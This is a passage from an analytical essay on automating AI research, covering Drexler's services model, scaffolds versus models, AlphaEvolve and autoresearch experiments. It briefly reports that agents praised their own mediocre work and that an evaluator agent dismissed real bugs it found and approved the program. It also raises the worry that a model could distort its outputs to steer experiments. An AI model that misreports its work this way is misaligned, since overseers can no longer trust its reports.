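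Drexler's reply is relevant to safety, where it matters a great deal whether the network as a whole pursues one long-term goal. It gives less support to the claim that automated research can do without agents. A network in which a model picks the next service contains an agent, even if that model's job lasts an hour and it has no wider goals. The same is true of a fixed workflow in which a model decides what to do next. To contain no agent, the network would have to pick services by a fixed rule.

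The information rule is a candidate, though a doubtful one. A program could run whichever experiment the rule selects, return the result to the Scientist AI and repeat. This arrangement would have tools and a loop, and although a programmer wrote the rule, the model's probabilities would largely determine what happens. For the safety case, whether the arrangement is called an agent or a search program matters less than whether the model could come to distort its probabilities to steer the experiments. The fixed training objective is supposed to prevent that.

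In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, asked what would stop people from assembling a general agent out of services as soon as the services existed. Shah agreed that Drexler had not argued the point strongly enough to convince everyone. He shared the intuition that general agents would take longer, but had trouble explaining why. One of his guesses was that machine learning was good at learning tasks and bad at explicit reasoning. Reasoning models have since removed most of the support for that guess, and an agent made from a language model and a scaffold looks a lot like what Wei Dai had in mind.

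### Connecting the pieces

Ngo also doubts that complex tasks divide as neatly as Drexler supposes. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on his background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service might "understand" the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote about them. He accepts that an AI system may have separate modules, but he objects to making people specify what each module does and how it connects to the others, because people don't know enough about how good thinking is organised.

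The baseline with the wrong batch size is a problem of this kind. One service trains the reference model, another trains the new one, and a third compares the two results. Each does its own task correctly, and the mistake is in how the tasks were combined.

Shah bases a similar prediction on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained on a whole task had beaten systems that people assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive before a single general agent, because structured approaches tend to work sooner and with less computation. But he thought the practical claim would hold later, because the agent would outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build it.

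Drexler answers that broad systems usually come from joining components. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers contains separate systems for vision, planning and speech, which its developers combined rather than carving them out of a single general system. He also argued that an AGI agent would be more complex to build. By 2023, he conceded that language models had weakened this argument considerably, since they showed that one system could hold a wide range of abilities. Ngo had predicted this, reasoning that if many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once.

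Developments since 2019 support Ngo and Shah's view of how developers would build models, but they are weaker evidence about how to organise research with those models. A fixed workflow can pass the full record of a project to the same general model at every call, so it loses far less information between steps than Ngo feared. The programmer still has to decide in advance what happens after each call.

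### Competition and the person in the loop

A person can join the tasks together if no model does. Ngo, like Gwern, expects competition to force that person out. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions and takes actions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats.

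In reply, Drexler separates basic research from applications. Better algorithms and architectures do not affect the outside world directly, so research on them needs little human guidance and can run fast. Applications need a lot of guidance, but finding out what people want is part of making a useful product and shouldn't count as delay. He thinks people have little incentive to hand major strategic decisions over to AI, because the stakes are high, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they receive. Ngo was not convinced that a person deciding on an AI's advice would really be in charge. He argued in later discussion that if the AI does the work of a chief executive and the human can only stop it, the human's role is closer to that of a board of directors.

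Drexler is most willing to take people out of the loop in basic research, where each experiment affects the choice of the next. Without a person, a fixed rule or a model has to make that choice. Services can match the speed of agents, but only by removing people, who are the easiest way to connect the services without an agent.

### Possible, competitive and safer

Drexler's report openly combines a forecast with a recommendation, and a reader can accept one without the other. Ngo finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He also thinks a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe. But he expects unified agents to overtake it eventually because their structure is more efficient, and he doubts that governments could coordinate to stop people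 from building them. He also thinks that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with an agent.

Bengio and colleagues argue mainly from risk. They argue that nobody yet knows how to give a powerful agent goals that reliably avoid unwanted behaviour, and that the possible harm is severe enough to justify precaution even though its likelihood is unknown. If they are right, companies have a strong reason to try a non-agentic approach. But that reason would be just as strong if the approach were slow or incomplete, so it is not evidence that a Scientist AI could automate research.

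The safety claim is also open to dispute. Wei Dai worried that services able to reduce risk might arrive late because they would depend on many simpler services, and that access to those simpler services would be hard to restrict in the meantime. Drexler himself warns that comprehensive services would make AGI agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it.

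## Whether the scaffold or the model holds agents back

People who expect agents, rather than Drexler's services, to automate AI research disagree about what limits the agents. Some make the bottleneck claim that models can already do much more than their scaffolds allow, so better software would bring quick gains. Others think a scaffold mostly makes up for a model's weaknesses and that the next model will make much of it unnecessary. The answer affects who can speed up AI research, because a small team can rewrite a scaffold in weeks, while only a few companies can afford to train a leading model.

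### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first view its best-known name, "unhobbling", in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models learn a great deal in training but are "hobbled" in use. Early language models, for example, had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing they produced, while a person would work it out on paper. Asking the model to reason step by step removed that handicap. Aschenbrenner also counted tools, scaffolds and longer inputs as forms of unhobbling.

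He thought the largest remaining gain would come from models working for longer. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word), which makes a 40-hour week about 240,000 tokens. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use millions would have the equivalent of months, even if it reasoned no better per token.

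Aschenbrenner called this unused capacity a "test-time compute overhang", with test-time compute meaning the computation a model uses to answer rather than to train. He guessed its size from a result in the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play could replace ten times more training. At a similar rate, 10,000 times more test-time compute might be worth roughly 1,000 times more training. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the trade-off could be much worse in research.

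Aschenbrenner's forecast that chatbots would turn into something like agents by 2027 has held up well. It is weaker evidence that the scaffold is the bottleneck, because what he calls "unhobbling" includes both tools and scaffolds, which leave the model unchanged, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alters it. He reports that OpenAI's training before release raised GPT-4's score on METR's agent tasks from 5% to 20%, and that a mixture of further training, tools and scaffolding then raised it to nearly 40%. He also expected that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, which would be another change to the model.

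### The case for better scaffolds in 2026

By 2026, some engineers treated scaffold design as a discipline of its own. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Addy Osmani cites the company HumanLayer, which blames most agent failures on configuration rather than on the model itself.

An engineer at Anthropic gave a more detailed argument in March 2026, based on attempts to have Claude build whole applications unaided. Agents tended to lose coherence as their context filled, and some stopped work early as they neared the context limit. They also praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The engineer's scaffold divided the job among three agents. A planner turned a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and reported faults.

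Separating the evaluator from the generator helped because it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. But in early runs the evaluator found real bugs, then dismissed them and approved the program. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. On one task, the full scaffold cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the scaffold produced a playable game.

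A research agent could benefit in the same way. In the learning-rate test, an evaluator told to check every baseline might have caught the mismatched batch size, with no change to the model. But somebody has to think of that instruction first, as with the fixed rules in the previous sections.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Improvements made after a model's main training are hard to compare, since one may add ten points on a mathematics test and another may halve the errors in a coding task. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. The calculation has four steps:

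1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its score without the improvement.
2. Measure the score p* that a model trained with the same compute reaches with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that an efficiently trained model would need to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Their example of chain-of-thought prompting shows how this works. The prompt includes a few solved problems with every step of the reasoning written out, and the model then reasons in the same way about a new problem. Google's PaLM model came in several sizes, including one with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 540 billion. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly

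compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives about 2.9 × 10^23 operations for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10^24 for the larger. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, step-by-step prompting raised the smaller model's score by more than the move to 540 billion parameters did. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 540/62, or nearly 9. The prompting needed no extra training, though it made each answer up to ten times as expensive.

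Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. These figures are out of date because they describe models from 2023 and earlier. Even then, the team found that step-by-step prompting helped more recent models less. The example also doesn't meet the definition. Larger models need more text to train efficiently, so two models of such different sizes can't both have been trained efficiently on the same 780 billion tokens.

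A gain can also be large simply because extra training does little for a task. For one combination of fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and majority voting, the team's formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and the team considered some of these estimates implausible. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so even a reliable figure for it would not support the bottleneck claim.

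The measure works least well for agents. A bare language model can't run a chemistry experiment or play Minecraft at all, so there is no sensible C′ to estimate. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many scaffolds. The learning-rate test would have the same problem, because a single-turn model can't start a training run, however large it is.

### The bitter lesson

The opposing view draws on the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes those systems. In chess, programs based on massive search beat programs built around human ideas of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced systems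 that contained knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's argument can be extended to scaffolds, though he was not writing about them. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan, then three hypotheses, then a critique contains a programmer's theory of how to do research. Raykar (2025) argues that such workflows were sometimes necessary for weaker models but now hinder stronger ones. He recommends giving the agent an environment that supplies feedback and letting it choose its own approach, which still requires a scaffold, but a much simpler one.

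Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added resets, which cleared the context and passed a structured note to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, no longer had the problem. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the resets "dead weight" and recommends checking whether the model still needs each part of a scaffold. The engineer who built the three-agent scaffold had also limited the generator to one feature at a time. He removed that rule with Opus 4.6, and the model worked coherently for over two hours.

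Sutton's lesson is an argument against the parts of a scaffold that prescribe how to think about a task. It is a much weaker argument against a loop, a set of tools or a bigger search budget. His two winning methods are search and learning, and a scaffold can do the searching. For example, a program that samples a million solutions to a coding problem and filters them uses computation in the way he recommends.

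Some parts of Anthropic's scaffold remained useful. Without the planner, Opus 4.6 began building straight away and produced programs with fewer features. The evaluator became a waste of money on tasks the new model could do reliably, but it still caught missing functions on harder ones. The engineer concluded that better models shift the useful combinations of scaffold components to harder tasks without reducing their number. If he is right, individual scaffolds go out of date quickly, but the work of designing them continues.

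### How training absorbs a scaffold

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and later became part of the model. In 2022, researchers fine-tuned a model on chains of reasoning that it had generated itself, and Davidson and colleagues report that this improved its results on several reasoning tests. Developers later used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which reason step by step without being prompted to. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) describes these models as a new dimension for scaling, since they use more computation on each answer as well as on training.

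The same process works for tools. Suppose that a developer gives a model a broken training script, a command line and a test that passes when the script runs properly. The model makes eight attempts and two succeed. In one simple method, each success scores 1 and each failure 0, and training adjusts the model according to

advantage = score − average score of the group

The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. The update makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If both successes involved reading the error log before changing the code, the model becomes slightly more likely to read the log first. After thousands of such tasks it may do so nearly every time, and then an instruction in the scaffold to read the log adds nothing.

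A better model can make better use of the same piece of scaffold, such as a memory folder. Anthropic gave models a folder for notes while they played Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the game's second town, and two of its 31 files contained nearly the same notes on caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including lessons from its own failures, and had won three of the game's badges.

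This kind of training needs something to score. Reid and colleagues point out that software suits it because programs can check the output and errors appear quickly. Agents do worse in long-range planning, where there is no correct answer to compare a plan with and early mistakes compound. So training should replace scaffolding for debugging sooner than scaffolding for choosing a research direction. On Epoch AI's list of research tasks, it would replace the scaffolding for "build" and "run" before the scaffolding for "decide".

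Some parts of a scaffold can't move into the model. However well a model plans, it needs a computer to run its code on, and a company may want to keep passwords out of its reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service designed around the difference between these parts and the ones that can move into the model. The service keeps the record of events, the loop that calls the model and the place where code runs behind separate interfaces, so that engineers can replace any one without affecting the others. Anthropic expects the interfaces to outlast any particular scaffold.

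### Size, compute and training for long tasks

The claim that the model holds agents back can refer to its size, its training compute or its training on long tasks. Size is the number of parameters. Training compute depends on both size and the amount of training data. By the formula above, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training on long tasks usually involves tools, and two models of equal size and training compute can differ greatly in how much of it they have had.

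Each of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 used more training compute than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the training that follows a model's main run, and applied it to a smaller model. The exact amounts are uncertain.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, on a possible reason for the change. He believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is his interpretation of OpenAI's thinking, but it fits the choice the company then made.

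These cases count against the idea that agents mainly need bigger models. They don't support the bottleneck claim either, because post-training changes the model, not the scaffold. Size and compute may still matter a good deal. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and a larger model might learn more from the same practice. But when a small model beats a large one, we can't credit the scaffold without knowing how developers trained each model.

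### What each view predicts

The two views predict different results when researchers hold either the model or the scaffold fixed.

| Comparison | If the scaffold is the main limit | If the model is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model in several scaffolds | Large differences, which persist with newer models | Differences that shrink with newer models, and old rules that begin to lower scores |
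| Several models in one simple scaffold | Small gains until someone improves the scaffold | Large gains with each better-trained model |
| An old model in the best scaffold against a new model in a simple one | The old model wins or comes close | The new model wins clearly |

The same results can easily seem to support both views. Suppose an old model completes 20% of a set of tasks in a simple scaffold and 45% in an elaborate one, while a new model completes 60% and 62%. The old model's 25-point gain from the elaborate scaffold looks like good evidence that the scaffold holds agents back, but the 40-point gain from using the new model in the simple scaffold looks like evidence that the model does. It is more useful to measure how the scaffold's advantage changes from one model to the next, which here falls from 25 points to 2.

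However, the tasks have to get harder as the models improve. If the new model can do nearly everything on the list, no scaffold can add much, and the results will favor the second view even if it is wrong. If the Anthropic engineer is right, the scaffold's advantage should shrink on the old tasks and reappear on tasks at the edge of what the new model can do. Scaffolds could then limit research agents for a long time, because research always has harder problems.

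An elaborate scaffold usually calls the model more often than a simple one, so it may perform better only because it uses more computation. A fair test would give the simple agent the same amount of computation, perhaps by letting it make several attempts and choose among them. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found that procedures supplied by a developer still helped agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but his experiments did not separate the effect of the procedures from that of the extra computation.

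Newer models often differ from older ones in size, compute and training all at once, so comparing several models in one scaffold makes it hard to tell which difference caused an improvement. A developer could isolate the effect of training on long tasks by testing the same model before and after that training, in the same simple scaffold. If the model's lack of practice is the limit, most of the improvement should appear in this test, even though the model is no larger. If the scaffold is the limit, the training should help little until someone also improves the scaffold.

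## Improvements to AI made without agents

Search programs were improving AI systems years before language models could work as agents. We can test both the strict claim and Drexler's forecast that tools could take over research one task at a time against their record. In each case, it matters what directed the work and how much of AI research it covered.

### The early record

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others, a method known as neural architecture search. A program trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on data not used in training, and used that accuracy as the reward for the proposing network. People still decided which parts a design could contain. Wijaya (2026) notes in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* that such limits may exclude important structural innovations, and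 that picking designs at random remains a strong baseline.

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, tried to build machine-learning algorithms without ready-made parts. It started from empty programs, randomly added or removed simple mathematical operations, and kept the programs that learned small image-recognition tasks best. The search arrived at small neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method researchers had known for decades.

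A similar search at Google produced something new in 2023. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into adjustments of a network's weights, and the program searched over the code of such rules. It found Lion, which works as follows (leaving out a term that shrinks the weights slightly at each step):

c = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

new weight = old weight − η·sign(c)

new m = β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g

Here g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade. Lion uses only the sign of c, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion needs less memory than Adam, the standard optimiser, because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. The search found the original program, and the researchers simplified it before publishing it.

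Models have also made training data for other models. In Anthropic's 2022 "constitutional AI" method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a written list of principles. A model then judged which of two answers followed the principles better, and these judgements replaced many human ratings. Transformer reports that at the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck described a "recursive self-improvement loop" in which each model helps to generate data for the next. Training data is one of the main inputs to a model, so producing it contributes to AI development. But constitutional AI, at least, is a fixed workflow. People wrote the principles and set the order of the steps, and the model did not decide what its successor needed to learn.

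### How AlphaEvolve works

The fullest case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a short loop runs the whole search:

1. A sampler takes one earlier program from a database as the "parent", along with several others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model answers with an edit, which consists of lines to find in the parent and lines to put in their place.
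4. The loop applies the edit and runs the new program through an evaluator, which is an automatic scorer written by the user.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, and starts again.

In one illustration, the parent program trains an image classifier that reaches an accuracy of 0.862. The prompt also contains an earlier version that reached 0.796. The model suggests making the network larger and adding regularisation, and its edit adds layers and changes the optimiser. The evaluator then trains the new network and measures its accuracy.

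AlphaEvolve uses two methods from evolutionary computing to keep its database from filling with near-copies, as it soon would if the search kept only the best program. One method keeps the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a 2026 paper on running encrypted computations on Google's chips, gives program length and code complexity as examples of what can distinguish the kinds. The other method divides the programs into "islands" that evolve largely apart. A user can also order the tests from easiest to hardest, so that weak candidates fail early and use less computation.

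AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), used the same basic idea on a much smaller scale. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from small models, and gained nothing from larger ones. Each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. Its evaluations can run for hours on specialised chips, so they can include training a network, which makes AlphaEvolve far more useful for AI research.

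### What it achieved at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known result for AI concerns a kernel, a low-level program for the matrix multiplications that take up much of a training run. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. Google's engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, used AlphaEvolve to search for a rule for choosing tile sizes on half of them, and tested the rule on the other half. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than a rule designed by experts did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

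The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. Running it 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its time (1 − 1/1.23), and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. In that case, by Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. A search program that improves one component at a time can save no more than each component's share of the total, although the savings add up. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve also reduced several months of engineering to days, though Google DeepMind (2025) put the original effort at weeks in its launch announcement.

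In another case, AlphaEvolve improved the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine wastes capacity when it runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, or the other way round. The rule that AlphaEvolve found is short enough to write out:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free, the job would use half of each, so the machine scores −3. A machine with 16 processors and 20 GB free scores about −4.6, because the job would leave 12 processors free but only 4 GB of memory. According to Novikov and colleagues, this rule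 recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The company preferred it to a rule learned by a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a compiled version of FlashAttention, a widely used program for part of a language model's computation, by 32%. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but tools that the company uses later in the design process independently removed the same bits. Outside AI, the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

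Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system of that name as a regular tool for designing Google's next generation of AI chips. It also credits the system with finding, in two days, better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. The companies are describing their own successes and don't say how many attempts failed, but their accounts suggest that the 2025 results were not isolated.

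### The model, the search and the formulation

Novikov and colleagues also ran an ablation test, removing parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. They used two tasks, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, and ran each version from three random seeds.

| Version | What changed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always received the same starting program | Both tasks |
| No context | The prompt contained no background on the problem | Both tasks |
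| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture of small and large ones | Matrix multiplication |
| No full-file evolution | The search could change only one function | Matrix multiplication |
| No evolved prompts | The model could not improve its own instructions | Matrix multiplication |

Every other version did worse than the full system. The result with a small model shows that the search program cannot make up for a weak model, and the team also found that AlphaEvolve performs better with better models. The result without evolution is evidence that the program around the model matters too. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the numbers, so it is hard to say which part matters most.

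Later work casts some doubt on the importance of evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler programs. One asked a model for many independent solutions and kept the best. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whether or not they had scored well. Each method was tested on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first program matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second on six. However, the test used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and AlphaEvolve's results, probably from a much larger budget, were far better on one of the nine. The simple programs also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than those in the original AlphaEvolve. A better model may need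 less help from an elaborate search, just as some scaffolds became less useful when models improved.

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem mattered more than which search method they used. On a problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and their three methods all matched this. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve found a known good solution in three of three runs when its prompt included expert hints, and in one of three without them.

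AlphaEvolve also relied on people. A user has to provide the evaluator and a working first program and mark the parts of the code that may change, and usually describes the problem as well. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by building their own ideas into the first program. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the open problems and advised on how to pose them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out of the goal only after seeing early results. People made these revisions between searches, whereas an agent might make them during a project.

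### Why Google calls it an agent

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a "coding agent" that "orchestrates an autonomous pipeline of computations". The label fits the system as a whole, which writes code, runs it, receives feedback and continues for days without supervision. It is clearly an agent under the broad definition Gwern uses.

The language model in AlphaEvolve only supplies the edits, and a fixed program selects which ones to keep. Evolutionary computing used the same kind of loop long before language models existed, but with hand-written rules for changing programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, describes it as essentially "an evolutionary system".

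The model still has some influence on the direction of the search. It receives earlier attempts with their scores, so it can build on ideas that keep working. In some set-ups it also rewrites its own instructions or grades qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. But it does not choose and carry out a sequence of steps. AlphaEvolve is therefore a counterexample to the strict claim for optimising kernels and similar tasks, except on Gwern's broad definition of an agent.

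### Autoresearch against classical search

These successes show that some improvements to AI don't require agents, but they don't show whether agents would have found them sooner. A direct comparison became possible in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch. In this small set-up, a coding agent tries to improve a program that trains a language model of about 50 million parameters. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes and reads the score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved and otherwise restores the old version.

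The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better, because a model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits. Five-minute runs allow about a hundred experiments overnight. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session that improved the score by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of data the program processes before each adjustment. The agent also found that one set of weights lacked regularisation, a standard way to stop weights growing too large, although skilled researchers had been tuning the code for months.

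*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on the same task: four classical methods, four that rely on a language model, and one that combines the two. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one processor and three random seeds. Most methods searched over 14 settings, such as network depth, batch size and several learning rates. A script extracted these settings from Karpathy's code, and the researchers chose the range for each. One of the language-model methods could instead rewrite the whole training program.

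The classical methods differ in how they use the results of earlier trials. TPE divides past trials into good and bad ones, estimates which settings are typical of each group, and tries settings that are much more typical of the good group. CMA-ES keeps a best guess and a distribution of likely settings around it, and shifts and reshapes the distribution as results come in. SMAC fits a statistical model that predicts scores from settings. Random search does not use earlier results.

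The table shows each main method's best score, averaged over three seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds. The starting program scored about 0.991.

| Method | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
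| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing by Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical methods, not a replacement. The evidence is strong for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. When it could only choose the 14 settings, it stayed close to the starting point and did worse than random search. Two other methods that used it to choose settings ran out of memory on about half of their trials, even though the prompts listed every earlier failure. The evidence is much weaker for Opus 4.6. When it edited code, it finished only 0.0002 behind TPE, far less than the variation between seeds, and its average was better than those of SMAC and CMA-ES. It therefore tied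 with TPE on quality, but it took more time overall, since the 24-hour limit didn't count the time that the language models took to answer.

This contest also included no agents in the sense used here. Ferreira and colleagues called each language model in a fixed loop, without tools, and a program ran the code and kept the best version. The study therefore compares ways of choosing candidates within a search program. It shows that ordinary statistics can do this job about as well as a leading model of early 2026, but an agent with tools might have done better.

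In the hybrid, CMA-ES proposed the settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model was given this proposal along with the state of the search, and it nearly always substituted its own. In one case it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware, and chose a type of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES has no information about hardware or attention, while the language model was poor at keeping track of hundreds of trials. When the language model handled 80% of trials, the results were worse than with CMA-ES alone. The best arrangement on this task therefore left a fixed program in control of most trials.

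### Searching beyond a fixed list

A search over a fixed list of settings can easily overlook a fault like the missing regularisation in Karpathy's program. Wijaya used a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to measure the value of a wider search. The agent could change anything in the training program in one condition, and only numerical settings such as learning rates in another. The study included 3,106 training runs on English text, proteins and a text notation for drug-like molecules.

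On English text, the unrestricted agent improved the average score from 1.153 to 1.123, while the restricted one reached only 1.147. Changes to the architecture therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the gain. On molecules, the restricted agent did better, apparently because the unrestricted agent used its limited trials on changes that helped less than tuning.

Despite the agent's freedom, two of its most useful discoveries were well-known techniques from language modelling, which it found without specific prompting. All 41 of its innovations worked almost equally well on the other kinds of data, so the designs it reached for each kind seem to differ more because of the path the search took than because the data required different designs.

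Another study favours language models more clearly. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two language models designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments, their best design scored 0.985, while random search had reached 0.965. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in results, which suggests that the models' knowledge of architectures was valuable. But Li built the software being tested, and random search is a weak baseline. The stronger method, TPE, only chose among designs that the language models had already produced, so the study did not compare it with them fairly. Li also found that most of the improvement over the full 27 days came from repairs to faulty infrastructure, which a search over designs would not have made.

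### The scorer and the phases it leaves out

Every system described here that searched for better code or designs relied on an automatic scorer and a problem that people had chosen. Because AlphaEvolve needs an automatic scorer, Novikov and colleagues put tasks that require manual experiments outside its scope. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, decided against using AlphaEvolve when they set out to automate whole research papers, partly because an expert has to define its measure of success in advance.

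A scorer also has to use little enough computing that a search can run it many times. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, but a search through 1,000 candidates would then take 100,000 hours. No company could train a thousand full-sized models to choose among designs, so researchers use small models and short runs. These can give misleading results. Wijaya trained 20 molecular designs for both five minutes and two hours, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.54. A search program will still select the designs that score best on such tests, and someone else has to notice when the winning design doesn't hold up at full scale.

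On Epoch AI's list of research phases, these systems cover the middle better than the ends:

| Phase | What the search programs did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Nothing beyond the choice of the next candidate | Chose the problem, the budget and when a result was good enough |
| Design | Found new rules, architectures and optimisers | Defined the search space and the measure of success |
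| Build | Wrote and changed the candidates' code | Wrote the first program and the evaluator |
| Run | Ran and scored large numbers of small experiments | Handled full-sized training runs |
| Analyse | Turned each result into a score | Checked correctness, explained results and reformulated problems |
| Communicate | Nothing | Reported findings and agreed on what to do with them |

These systems cover almost none of "decide" or "communicate", and little of "analyse". In principle, a fixed workflow could ask a model to propose a problem, write the scorer and start a search, without giving it control of the steps in between. None of these systems worked that way, so it is unclear from them whether those phases require agents or whether nobody has yet made a serious attempt without them.

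## How far one answer falls short of a long run of steps

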